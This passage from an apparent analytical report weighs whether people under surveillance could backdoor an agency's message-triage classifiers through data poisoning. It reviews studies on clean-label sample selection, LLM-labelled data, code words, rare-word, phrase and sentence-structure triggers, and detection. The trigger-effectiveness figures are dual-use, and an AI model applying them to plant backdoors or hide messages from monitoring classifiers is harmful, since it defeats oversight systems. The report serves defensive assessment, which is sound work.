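An attacker can also poison texts that a surrogate model already misclassifies, without rewording them, as Kirci and Gursoy did in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*. They used a surrogate model to estimate the probability of the correct label for each text in the target class, then compared four ways of choosing which texts to poison. They tested 48 combinations of four models, three datasets and four kinds of trigger, poisoning 2 per cent of the training data in each.

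| Texts chosen for poisoning | Average attack success rate | Combinations with the best result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 42.2% | 8 |
| Lowest probability of the correct label | 67.7% | 24 |
| Probability just above 50% | 55.2% | 11 |
| Probability just below 50% | 53.1% | 9 |

The last column adds up to more than 48 because of ties. The averages conceal very large differences. The next table gives BERT's success rates in per cent, first with texts chosen at random and then with the lowest-probability texts.

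| Trigger | Long film reviews | Film-review sentences | Hate-speech posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 10.0 → 62.0 | 76.3 → 74.0 | 0.0 → 100.0 |
| Inserted words | 6.5 → 93.9 | 93.1 → 99.5 | 96.4 → 96.9 |
| Writing style | 81.7 → 99.0 | 28.0 → 30.7 | 0.0 → 21.0 |
| Sentence structure | 40.7 → 95.3 | 36.3 → 55.3 | 36.3 → 36.3 |

An unpoisoned BERT model mislabelled 7 per cent of the long reviews, so a success rate of 6.5 per cent means the inserted words had no effect. With better-chosen texts, the same trigger worked on nearly every review. The gain was largest on these long reviews and often small elsewhere. It also depended on the victim's model. Averaged over all triggers and datasets, the success rate against RoBERTa rose from 19 to 61 per cent, while against an LSTM it rose only from 58 to 61 per cent.

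Some of the improvement probably comes from failed training runs. In 13 of the results on hate-speech posts, accuracy was exactly 86.0 per cent and the success rate was zero, as would happen if the model gave every post the same label. Two results on film reviews show the same problem, with accuracy at about 50 per cent. Six of these 15 runs used randomly chosen texts, and only one used the lowest-probability texts. Leaving the seven affected combinations out of both averages changes the success rates to 49 and 69 per cent and reduces the advantage from about 25 points to 21. Some random-choice results are also identical to three decimal places on two different datasets, which suggests a copying error. The lowest-probability texts still do better, but the exact size of their advantage is uncertain.

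Results for the same dataset also vary between papers. Kirci and Gursoy reached 93 per cent on film-review sentences by inserting words into about 140 randomly chosen texts. Chen and colleagues reached only 56 per cent with about 350 texts in a training set of the same size. Kirci and Gursoy chose words from a short list, while Chen and colleagues inserted a single word, which may explain part of the difference. An agency should therefore treat any single figure for the number of messages needed as a rough guide.

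*Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that makes a model misclassify one particular text chosen in advance. The attacker generates correctly labelled training texts that the model represents internally in much the same way as the chosen text. About 40 were enough for a success rate near 100 per cent on film-review sentences. This is not a backdoor as defined here, because nothing in the chosen text acts as a trigger. The attacker would have to know the later message before the poisoning began, and would normally need a new set of training texts for each message.

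*BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) spreads the trigger over many ordinary words. The attack finds words in the training data that already correlate slightly with the target label, then adds more of them to texts of that class. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, the success rate was 62.8 per cent on film-review sentences and 79.1 per cent on hate-speech posts. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, partly funded the work. More recent clean-label work, such as *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), uses subtle features of style as triggers.

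### What a surveillance target would have to know

The lower-effort attacks all assume the attacker knows something about the victim's data or model. A surveillance target would lack most of that knowledge, so a defender needs to know how well each attack works without it.

Kirci and Gursoy assume the attacker can read the entire training set, and Gan and colleagues build their poisoned texts from it. A surveillance target can read only the messages they send and receive. *BITE* includes a direct test of this restriction, in which the attacker sees only the texts it contributes.

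| Dataset | Full training set visible | Only the attacker's own texts visible | Fixed sentence structure as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 62.8% | 32.3% | 30.9% |
| Hate-speech posts | 79.1% | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Emotions in tweets | 47.6% | 30.9% | 33.2% |

When the attacker had no access to the rest of the data, the elaborate method did about as well as using a single sentence structure, and clearly worse on hate-speech posts. Even this test favored the attacker, because the attacker's texts came from the same dataset as all the others. One person's messages may differ from the rest of an agency's traffic in subject, dialect and length.

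Only the results for randomly chosen texts can be achieved without seeing the training set. These include Gupta and Krishna's figures of nearly 3,000 and 1,500 examples, and Kirci and Gursoy's average success rate of 42 per cent.

The attacker needs a surrogate model that makes mistakes similar to those of the victim's model, to predict which harmless texts the victim's model would misclassify. Gupta and Krishna argue that the attacker does not need the victim's data, because texts that fool one model often fool another. But in their film-review and inference experiments, they used public models that other developers had fine-tuned on those datasets. Chen and colleagues gave their attacker a subset of the training data and found that a group of surrogates worked better than a single one.

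Kirci and Gursoy varied the type of surrogate but trained every one on the victim's own training set. Even so, a poorly matched surrogate could make the attack much less successful. When RoBERTa was the victim and the texts were long film reviews, the attack succeeded 86 to 91 per cent of the time with a surrogate of a similar type, but 5 per cent of the time with an LSTM.

No public model has been trained on an agency's labelled intercepts, and a surveillance target has no collection of other people's messages of interest to train one on. A surrogate trained on news or social media might make some of the same mistakes as the agency's classifier, but none of these experiments tested a surrogate trained on such different data. The four-fifths saving is therefore unproven in this setting. A person could still happen to write harmless messages that the classifier misjudges, but would not know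 which ones.

In every experiment, the attacker knows the list of classes and picks the one the trigger should produce. A surveillance target could easily guess the labels "routine" and "of interest", but a real system might sort messages by subject, urgency or the desk that handles them. If analysts divided the person's harmless messages among family, business and travel, the model would associate the trigger weakly with three labels instead of strongly with one.

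That might still be enough to keep a message from an analyst, as long as nobody reads messages in any of the three categories. In all the text experiments, only the target label counted as success, so the results neither support nor rule out this partial effect.

A clean-label attack needs messages that analysts would label "routine". Public datasets come already labeled, but an agency's labels depend on analysts, who may know who sent a message and what else that person has done. If they label everything from a known suspect "of interest", the suspect's harmless messages no longer qualify for the attack. Training would then link the repeated phrase to "of interest", so the phrase would draw attention to later messages instead of hiding them. None of the attacks described above would work under this kind of labeling.

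The danger is therefore greater when the agency does not yet suspect the sender, or when analysts label messages without seeing the sender's name. But labelling by sender also trains the classifier to flag innocent conversation.

Adding the trigger can also change which label fits the text. In *BITE*, human judges scored whether poisoned film reviews kept their original sentiment. The scores were 0.80 for texts rewritten in a different style, 0.78 for texts with the spread-out trigger words and 0.62 for texts forced into one sentence structure. Gan and colleagues did better, with annotators judging 99 to 100 per cent of their labels correct.

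The sentiment of a film review is usually easy to judge, but whether a private conversation matters to an intelligence agency is much less clear. A hurried analyst is most likely to mark a harmless message "of interest" if it is one that a classifier also finds suspicious. Seeming suspicious makes these messages effective as poison but also risky for the attacker, because a few counterexamples can cancel many poisoned messages, as in the worked example.

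The number of messages needed is another obstacle. At 50 messages a day, it would take a target 60 days to get 3,000 poisoned messages into the training data, if the agency collects, labels and trains on every one. If the agency labels only one message in ten, it would take 600 days. A group could share the work, but all its members would have to repeat the same unusual feature.

### When a model assigns the labels

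These figures assume that people label the messages, but labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so an agency may leave much of it to software. In semi-supervised learning, for example, developers label a small set of examples, use the model to predict labels for a much larger unlabelled set, and then train the model on its high-confidence predictions.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker can exploit this with very little data. He tried to make an image model misclassify one chosen picture. The poisoned examples formed a gradual series from a picture the model could already label correctly to the chosen one. During training, the model labeled the first picture correctly, then gave the same label to each successive picture until it reached the chosen one.

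Across three datasets and three training methods, the attack succeeded in 67 per cent of trials with 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled images poisoned, and in 91 per cent with 0.5 per cent poisoned. Earlier clean-label attacks on fully labelled image sets needed to poison about 1 per cent. The more accurate training methods were also more vulnerable, and Carlini suggests this is because they learn more from the unlabelled data.

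When the attacker knew none of the training examples, about half of the attacks succeeded at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent. In the other half, the model still gave the chosen picture a wrong label, but not the one the attacker wanted. In a triage system with several low-priority classes, any wrong label might be enough to hide a message.

This attack does not carry over directly to intercepted messages. Blending two pictures pixel by pixel is easy, but no equivalent method gradually turns one message into another while keeping every step readable. Carlini also did not study backdoors, and ran only eight trials in most settings because each took many hours of computing.

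*The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) did study backdoors, again in images. The attacker knew the classes and the training method but had none of the victim's data. Poisoning 0.2 per cent of the training data made the trigger work more than 80 per cent of the time in most combinations of dataset and method. In *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Connor and Emanuele (2022) also poisoned only unlabelled examples and report average success rates of up to 96.9 per cent.

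Shejwalkar and colleagues found that an attack works better when the model guesses the altered images' labels correctly than when the attacker tries to trick it into guessing false ones. An earlier attack that relied on false labels had a success rate of around 1 per cent when the attacker could not see the labelled data, because the altered images did not reliably receive the false label. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead used images that belonged to the target class. The model labelled them correctly from their content, trained on those labels, and came to rely on the trigger because it was simpler than the content.

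This seems to conflict with the finding that correctly labelled poison is weak. The results probably differ because these models had very few labelled examples, sometimes only 100, so they had not learned the content well and learning the trigger still reduced their error. An agency that starts training a classifier for a new dialect with a few hundred labelled messages would be in a similar position.

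Small image patches mostly failed as triggers because the training methods randomly crop or cover parts of each picture. Only a pattern across the whole image worked reliably. Text triggers may face a similar limit, depending on how an agency varies its messages during training, but these image experiments can't establish this.

The agency could also have a separate language model label the messages, then train a smaller, cheaper classifier on those labels. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, tested this method without an attacker. They trained RoBERTa on labels from the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, and compared the results with training on correct labels.

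| Task | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, labels from 3B model | Accuracy, labels from 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% |
| Political stance | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% |

Both the labelling model and the classifier trained on its labels did worst on the rarer classes. On the tweets, the labels from the 7-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 7 points and macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally, by 19 points. "Of interest" would be a rare class in most triage systems.

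More data does not solve this. Lu and Smith divide a classifier's error into a part caused by limited training data and a part caused by differences between the machine-assigned labels and the true ones. Additional machine-labelled messages reduce only the first part. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) similarly distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, such as when a model regularly mislabels text on certain topics or in certain styles.

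Systematic labelling errors could greatly reduce the number of messages needed to poison the classifier. Suppose the labelling model often mistakes messages of interest for routine ones when they use a certain dialect or roundabout phrasing. If some of those mislabelled messages also contain a recurring phrase, each teaches the classifier to associate the phrase with routine messages far more strongly than a harmless message containing it would. The sender would have carried out a dirty-label attack without any access to the labels. In Gupta and Krishna's experiments, a dirty-label attack needed fewer than 300 poisoned examples, compared with 3,000 for an attack using correctly labelled examples.

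Someone could also try to cause such errors on purpose. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) studies rewording that keeps a text's meaning but makes a language model misclassify it. A surveillance target would have to do this without seeing the labelling model's answers, but if that model is publicly available, it would be easier to study than the agency's own classifier.

No experiment described here covers the whole sequence, from the labelling model's mistake to a working backdoor in a classifier trained on its labels. The closest recent result concerns a chatbot safety filter retrained on examples supplied by a language model. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that poisoning 1 per cent of those examples made the filter reject every harmless question in certain formats.

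Lu and Smith tested small labelling models and expect the problem to shrink as models improve. An agency with millions of messages to label may still choose a small model because it is cheaper to run.

They also had people correct some of the 7-billion-parameter model's labels. Replacing the labels it was least certain about helped little, and on the tweets it lowered accuracy from 83.9 to 81.6 per cent. Asking the model several times with different examples, and replacing the labels that changed, raised accuracy to 89.2 per cent. Both methods select labels by the model's uncertainty, so neither would catch a message that the model confidently and repeatedly mislabels. To find those, analysts would have to check a random sample of the messages the model labels "routine".

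## Do code words and stock phrases make good triggers?

In private messages, people often open with the same greeting, close with the same blessing, and sometimes agree on an innocent word for something they want to hide. Any of these habits could recur often enough for a triage classifier to learn from it. Code words make weak triggers, even though some people under surveillance already use them, because a good code word is common and fits its context.

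### How well software finds code words

*Detecting Word Substitutions in Text* (Fong, Roussinov and Skillicorn, 2008) reports that Al Qaeda for a time used "wedding" to mean "attack". The word is well suited to fooling a human reader, since both events have a time, a place and participants who must all arrive, but it is less suited to fooling software. "Attack" is the 1,072nd most common word in English and "wedding" the 2,912th, so a program that counts words might flag "wedding" as unusually frequent.

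Fong and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the replacement is about as common as the original. They took 1,714 sentences from the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company, and made a copy of each with the first noun replaced by the next most frequent noun. They then used nine measures to estimate whether the noun fitted its sentence, based on how often words occur together on the web. Each measure alone caught 43 to 84 per cent of the altered sentences and wrongly flagged 21 to 52 per cent of the originals. A decision tree that combined them caught 95 per cent and wrongly flagged 11 per cent.

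Those substitutions were easier to spot than a real code would be, because many produced nonsense. In one, "vote" replaced "agent", so a vote helps a passenger with baggage. A code word like "wedding" makes sense wherever people discuss times and guests. The researchers found that about a third of their errors came from replacements that happened to fit.

False alarms are also a problem at scale. If one sentence in a million contains a substitution, a detector with a 10 per cent false alarm rate wrongly flags about 100,000 sentences for each real substitution. Fong and colleagues suggest flagging a message only when at least three of its sentences look suspicious, and estimate that this would wrongly flag about 1.2 per cent of messages. For ten-sentence messages with independent errors, the correct figure is about 7 per cent. The rule also can't flag the many text messages that have fewer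 than three sentences.

Repeating a code word makes it easier to find. Skillicorn's *Detecting Related Message Traffic* describes a way to link intercepted messages from unknown senders by looking for words that several messages share and use with the "wrong" frequency. Poisoning a classifier requires repeating the trigger, so a phrase that recurs in hundreds of messages could reveal who is writing them.

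Later methods make more use of context. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) hid the names of drugs, weapons and sexual terms in online posts and had a language model fill the gaps. It discarded sentences where almost any word would fit, then ranked the other words that fit the remaining gaps. This helps with words like "pot" and "coke", whose innocent uses had misled older methods that gave each word a single meaning.

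Among the top 20 candidates for each subject, 45 per cent were known euphemisms for drugs, 45 per cent for weapons and 40 per cent for sexual terms. Some of the apparent mistakes were real drug slang missing from the reference list. Working out what a euphemism meant was harder. The first guess was right 20 per cent of the time for drugs and about a third of the time for weapons and sexual terms. An analyst could use such a list for leads, but would have to check every entry.

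Large language models are better at detecting coded language. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested them on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8 per cent of which contained coded language. GPT-5.4 classified 84 per cent of the posts correctly when given a description of 11 ways to disguise meaning, and 79 per cent without it. Two older methods based on word similarity scored 52 and 59 per cent, close to the 55 per cent a program would score by labelling every post as uncoded.

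GPT-5.4 was less accurate at locating the coded words. It found 62 per cent of the expressions that human annotators had marked, and 71 per cent of the expressions it picked out were correct. Models also make different errors, so an agency would have to choose between missing more codes and reading more false alarms. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on Chinese online reviews and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded language but raised more false alarms, while a small Qwen model was right most often when it reported a code.

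These results probably overstate performance on private codes. People who disguise words on TikTok want strangers to understand them, and the annotators could mark only the codes they recognised. Two people who have agreed on a meaning in person may leave no clue in the text.

### Triggers by accident and by design

Code words and deliberately repeated phrases tend to appear in different messages, so they acquire different labels.

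Code words appear in sensitive messages. If analysts understand the code, they label those messages "of interest", and the word draws attention to the people who use it. If they don't, they label the messages "routine", which has the same effect as a dirty-label attack. A code word is therefore most likely to become an accidental trigger while analysts don't understand it.

Even then, the group's own messages may make little difference. Other people write about real weddings, so the classifier probably already associates the word with routine traffic. Engineers could check whether the group had created a backdoor by training a comparison model without the group's messages and seeing whether the word still had the same effect.

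Words with no hidden meaning may be more likely to become accidental triggers. The name of a small village, a family nickname or a dialect word can recur in one group's harmless messages and rarely anywhere else. Zhu and colleagues note that some euphemisms in their data may be a community's ordinary names for things. On a forum about drugs, someone who always wrote "marijuana" instead of "pot" might look like an undercover police officer.

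A phrase repeated to poison a classifier doesn't need to mean anything, and the sender can keep it to harmless messages until they want to use it as a trigger. Researchers have tested deliberate triggers directly by planting many words and phrases in training data and measuring the effect. The evidence for accidental triggers is indirect. Some models learned to associate "nobody" and "never" with contradiction without an attacker's involvement, but those words were not codes.

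### Rare words and inserted sentences

The simplest deliberate trigger is a string of letters that rarely occurs in normal text. In 2020, Kurita and colleagues adapted Gu and colleagues' BadNet attack from images to text by inserting short, meaningless strings at random positions. Dai and colleagues had used a whole sentence in the 2019 experiment on film reviews. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that such insertions succeed more than 90 per cent of the time and sometimes 100 per cent.

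Meaningless strings work well as triggers because they almost never appear elsewhere in the training data, so no other examples contradict their link to the target label. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) compared several attacks and found that one using rare strings had the highest success rate, but it made the text less fluent and the attack easier to detect.

In real messages, these strings would look like typing errors, and a recipient or analyst who saw the same error every day would wonder about it. They would work even less well in phone calls, where the speaker would have to pronounce them and the transcriber would have to write them down the same way each time.

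*Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) measured how easily software could spot both kinds of trigger. The software removed each word of a text in turn and used a language model to measure how much more natural the rest became. It flagged the 10% of words whose removal helped most as suspicious. The table shows the results for BERT as percentages.

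| Texts | Rare word: attack success | Rare word: flagged | Sentence: attack success | Sentence: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.3 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 0.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Yelp reviews | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| Tweets | 100.0 | 69.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Online comments | 98.8 | 70.4 | 99.5 | 1.2 |

Rare words were harder to spot in tweets and online comments, which already contained unusual swear words. They would probably also be hard to spot in private messages full of slang, nicknames and misspellings. The test was more lenient for sentences, since a sentence was flagged only if more than half its words looked suspicious. Even so, the difference is large, and it suggests that this kind of software would be much less likely to detect a stock phrase than a meaningless string.

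Human readers notice inserted sentences more easily. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* tested a fixed sentence as a trigger on film-review sentences, with correct labels and 5 per cent of the data poisoned. The trigger succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time, but readers overlooked it in only about 22 per cent of cases. It was often inserted in the middle of another sentence, which made that sentence ungrammatical. People who write their own messages can put a greeting where greetings belong, so an analyst would have less reason to notice it.

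Yang and colleagues poisoned texts from the other classes and changed their labels, which a surveillance target cannot do. Much of the research still changes labels in this way. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), for example, did so in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, which tested a defence against rare strings and fixed phrases in models from BERT up to 7 billion parameters. Success rates close to 100 per cent are therefore a poor guide to what a person could achieve with correctly labelled messages.

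### Why common words are weaker

A common word already appears under every label, so in the naive Bayes example a few hundred extra messages would hardly change its effect on the prediction. Neural classifiers can still learn triggers based on common words. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) tested triggers based on words of different frequencies in a set of film-review sentences. Even those based on "film", which occurs 1,162 times in the data, succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time at the start or end of a text. Triggers based on rarer words did only slightly better.

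The word's position probably explains much of this, because even a common word like "film" is unusual when it is tacked onto the end of a review. When the researchers put triggers in the positions that a language model scored as most natural, success fell by about 8 per cent for common words, while rare words still succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time. The poisoning was also very heavy, with poisoned, falsely labelled texts making up half of the training data in the main experiments.

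Two other results from *BadNL* support the idea that natural wording makes a weak trigger. When a language model chose a suitable trigger word for each text, the classifier no longer had a single word to learn, and the success rate fell to 50.3 per cent. *BadNL* also tested changes of verb tense as triggers. On long film reviews, a tense that 44 per cent of reviews already contained was about 10 per cent less successful than a rare one. On a dataset where only 5.3 per cent of texts contained that tense, the difference was half a per cent.

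A common greeting makes a weak trigger. "Good morning" appears in messages of every kind, so one person's use of it gives the classifier almost no information. An unusual blessing, or a greeting used in only one village, could be a stronger trigger, but it would also make the messages easier to trace to a small group.

### Combinations of ordinary words

Several common words can form a rare combination, so a trigger could be distinctive without containing any odd word. In one synonym-based method, Chen and colleagues replaced a single word with the least common of its ten nearest neighbours in meaning, as estimated by a language model. When the replacement was at the end of the text, the attack succeeded 90 to 97 per cent of the time on three datasets of reviews. But some replacements changed the meaning, and in one example "offers" became "denies".

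In a separate 2021 paper, Qi and colleagues used a combination of synonym substitutions as the trigger. *Hidden Killer* describes such triggers as hard to notice. But *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* reports similarity scores of 0.68 to 0.73 between altered and original texts for this method, compared with 0.79 to 0.87 for its own method. The substitutions might therefore escape a reader's notice but slightly change what the message says.

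People who write their own messages can choose their words instead of altering an existing text. They would still have to make the same set of choices in hundreds of messages, which would be hard to keep up in a conversation. It is easier to imagine someone creating a trigger by accident, since most people have favourite words that they habitually use together. None of the substitution experiments tested such habits.

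### When a trigger fires by mistake

A trigger made of several words may also work when only some of them are present. Yang and colleagues showed this with a sentence about seeing a film with friends at a nearby cinema the previous weekend. The full sentence made a poisoned BERT model give the target label to 96 per cent of film reviews from the other class. A version that mentioned only the friends did so for 94 per cent, one with only the weekend for 93 per cent, and one with only the cinema for 40 per cent. An unpoisoned model gave the target label to 6 or 7 per cent of the same reviews.

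The model's attention scores suggest why. When the sentence was present, the part of BERT that produces the final label gave most of its attention to the sentence's words and very little to the rest of the review. A fragment of the sentence still drew enough attention to decide the label.

Yang and colleagues measure this problem with the *false triggered rate*. A fragment's rate is the attack success rate when testers add only that fragment. The complete trigger's rate is the average over fragments that people might plausibly write. Using five fragments for each trigger, they found average rates of 55 to 72 per cent on the three sets of reviews, 88 per cent on tweets and 99 per cent on online comments.

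The testers added the fragments themselves, so these figures measure how often a fragment sets off the trigger when it is present. They don't show that more than half of innocent messages would do so, because that also depends on how often the fragment occurs. A fragment of an unusual blessing might hardly ever appear in other people's messages, while part of an everyday greeting could appear in thousands.

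*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured false activation on ordinary text instead. It planted triggers of one to five words in language models that can use software tools, then gave them 5,000 general requests. One-word triggers fired by mistake on about 1 per cent of the requests, and triggers of four or five words on 0.1 per cent. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' findings, because ordinary requests rarely contain most of a longer trigger. But even a rate of 0.1 per cent would cause 1,000 false activations a day in a stream of a million daily messages.

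Yang and colleagues also made a trigger more exact. They chose three words and trained the model on texts that contained only two of them, with the correct labels from both classes. The model learned to ignore incomplete sets, and the false triggered rate fell to between 4 and 10 per cent. They also adjusted the model's internal representations of the three words directly, which a surveillance target could not do because it does not control the training process. The target would also need correctly labelled messages of interest that contained parts of the phrase.

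Other people's messages might unintentionally make the classifier less likely to rely on fragments of a trigger phrase, if those fragments already occur in both routine messages and messages of interest. The same messages would weaken the complete trigger if its distinctive part were too short.

Yang and colleagues treat false activation as a risk to the attacker, because users who see wrong results may discover the backdoor. In triage, the people whose messages set off the trigger never see the label. Most of their messages are routine, so the trigger doesn't change their label. The harm comes when it hides someone else's message of interest, perhaps one with no connection to the person who planted the phrase.

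A trigger phrase that often appears in strangers' messages is harder to keep working, because the model will wrongly discard those messages too. If the agency regularly checks its discarded traffic, each error that analysts correct can become a counterexample in the next training set.

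## Can sentence structure act as a trigger?

Two messages can have no words in common and still share a grammatical pattern. "When the shop closes, I'll call you" and "If it rains, they won't play" both put a subordinate clause first and the main clause second. If someone always wrote like this, an analyst who read the messages or counted their words would find no repeated phrase.

Neural classifiers can learn a sentence structure as a trigger, and in the best-known experiment it worked almost as well as an inserted word. But the researchers used software to rewrite at least a fifth of the training texts and gave those texts false labels. There is far weaker evidence that this would work for a surveillance target, who would have to write the sentences by hand, in much smaller numbers, and leave the labelling to the agency.

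### Parse trees and templates

A parse tree shows how the words of a sentence group into phrases. Qi and colleagues illustrate this in *Hidden Killer* with the sentence "I like apples." The top layer is the whole sentence (S). The second layer contains the noun phrase "I" (NP), the verb phrase "like apples" (VP) and the full stop. Below that, the verb phrase divides into the verb "like" and the noun phrase "apples".

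A syntactic template keeps only the top two layers of the parse tree, so this sentence has the template S(NP)(VP)(.). The sentence "My older brother sold his car on Tuesday." has a bigger tree but the same template.

Most of the experiments use the template S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.) as the trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) explains that SBAR stands for a subordinate clause, such as one that begins with "when". The subject, the predicate and the full stop follow the comma. In one example from Qi and colleagues, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure."

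*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls triggers "syntactic" when they consist of fixed words or symbols, so its results don't show whether sentence structure can act as a trigger.

### How well the trigger worked

Qi and colleagues parsed every training sentence and counted the templates. From the 20 templates most common in the training data of their paraphrasing software, they chose the one rarest in the data they wanted to poison. They chose the same template for all three datasets.

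The software, a neural network called SCPN, then rewrote randomly chosen training texts to fit the template. The researchers discarded paraphrases that repeated words or that a language model scored as very unnatural. They gave the rest the target label and trained the classifiers as usual. To measure the attack success rate, they rewrote test texts from the other classes in the same way.

The datasets were film-review sentences, social media posts labelled offensive or inoffensive, and news reports on four subjects. The poisoning rate was 20 per cent for BERT and for a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads each text in both directions. It was 30 per cent for BERT models that later went through clean fine-tuning (further training on data without the trigger). Accuracy on text without the trigger never fell by more than 2.3 points.

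A high success rate can be misleading here, because rewriting a sentence may by itself make a classifier misjudge it. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* by giving the rewritten texts to models trained only on clean data. The table shows the percentage of rewritten texts from other classes that received the target label, using their figures for unpoisoned models and those from *Hidden Killer* for poisoned ones.

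| Dataset | Training texts | BiLSTM: unpoisoned → poisoned | BERT: unpoisoned → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 6,920 | 47.6 → 93.1 | 25.5 → 98.2 |
| Offensive posts | 11,916 | 5.3 → 98.4 | 3.8 → 99.2 |
| News reports | 108,000 | 4.8 → 98.5 | 6.0 → 99.9 |

Shen and colleagues report 94.1 per cent for the poisoned BERT model on news, but *Hidden Killer* lists that number as the model's clean accuracy. The table gives the correct figure.

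On posts and news, the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. On film reviews, a clean BERT model classified a quarter of the rewritten negative sentences as positive, and a clean BiLSTM did so for almost half. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because some rewritten sentences are unlike anything in the training data and some no longer mean what the original meant. Their results for sentence structure don't support their other claim, that most errors under attacks of this kind come from something other than the trigger. Even on film reviews, poisoning raised the success rate by 73 points for BERT and 45 for the BiLSTM.

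These experiments show that a classifier can learn to link a sentence structure to a label, but not that a surveillance target could create such a link. A poisoning rate of 20 per cent meant rewriting about 21,600 news reports. For the agency in the earlier example, which had 10,000 labelled messages, it would mean 2,000 messages. One person or a small group is unlikely to write a fifth of an agency's training data.

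### What happens when other people write the same way

Qi and colleagues also tested six templates of very different frequency as triggers against BERT, using the film-review sentences.

| Share of training sentences that already had the template | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32.16% | 88.9% | 86.6% |
| 17.20% | 94.2% | 89.7% |
| 5.60% | 95.0% | 90.2% |
| 1.40% | 95.4% | 89.2% |
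| 0.02% | 95.8% | 89.8% |
| 0.01% | 96.9% | 90.4% |

The most common template was the plain S(NP)(VP)(.), as in "I like apples." The rarest was the one with the subordinate clause in front, which made up 0.01 per cent of the training set, or about one sentence. Rarer templates made better triggers, as expected from the earlier word-count example, because fewer ordinary negative sentences shared their structure and acted as counterexamples.

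Surprisingly, the most common template still worked very well, partly because the poisoning was heavy. About 2,200 training sentences already had this structure, and presumably about half of them were negative. If the poisoning rate was again 20 per cent, the researchers added almost 1,400 examples with a positive label, so about 70 per cent of all sentences with the structure would have had that label. At a poisoning rate of 2 per cent, the figure would be about 53 per cent, which is a very weak signal. At that same rate, the figure for the rarest template would still be close to 100 per cent.

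The clean accuracy figures suggest that the classifier learned something besides the template. Roughly a sixth of ordinary sentences are negative and have the most common structure. If that structure alone had set off the backdoor nearly nine times in ten, the model would have misjudged most of these sentences, and clean accuracy would have dropped by more than 10 points. But it was less than 4 points lower than with the rarest template. The model could evidently tell many of the software's paraphrases from sentences that people had written in the same structure, perhaps because the paraphrases were oddly worded. Someone writing without the software would not leave those clues in the training data.

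For triage, this means that a structure many innocent people use makes a poor trigger. Suppose a third of all messages have a certain structure, whatever their label, and somebody deliberately uses it in another 200 of the 9,000 routine messages in the earlier example. The likelihood ratio for "routine" would be about 1.07, compared with 22.4 for a phrase that no one else uses.

However, only messages of interest count as true counterexamples. If a sentence structure is common in family chat but rare in the messages analysts flag, it is already associated with "routine" messages before anyone tries to exploit it.

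A surveillance target would have trouble finding a rare sentence structure, because how often a structure appears depends on the collection of text. Opening with a subordinate clause is rare in film-review sentences, many of which are fragments, but normal in messages about arrangements, such as "When you get here, ring the bell." Qi and colleagues could count the templates in their training data before choosing one, but a surveillance target cannot count those in an agency's training data.

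### Do better language models learn the pattern more easily?

BERT was easier to backdoor than the BiLSTM, and Qi and colleagues suspected this was because BERT is better at recognising syntax. To check, they froze each victim model and trained a small classifier on its internal representations to tell rewritten film-review sentences from original ones. The classifier was right 78.4 per cent of the time with the BiLSTM and 96.6 per cent with BERT. They concluded that more powerful models may be more susceptible because such models are better at learning all kinds of features.

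The comparison supports this idea but doesn't prove it. The researchers probed models that had already learned the backdoor, so the ability to spot rewritten sentences could be a result of the poisoning rather than the reason the attack works. The extra classifier might also have picked up the software's wording. Probe accuracy and attack success also don't always rise together. BERT after clean fine-tuning scored 93.2 per cent on the probe, well above the BiLSTM, but its attack success rate was slightly lower.

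Compared with the unpoisoned baselines from Shen and colleagues, the gap between the two models looks larger on film reviews, where poisoning added 73 points for BERT and 45 for the BiLSTM. On the other two datasets, it added between 93 and 95 points for both models. An older network such as the BiLSTM may be at a disadvantage only when it has few examples to learn from.

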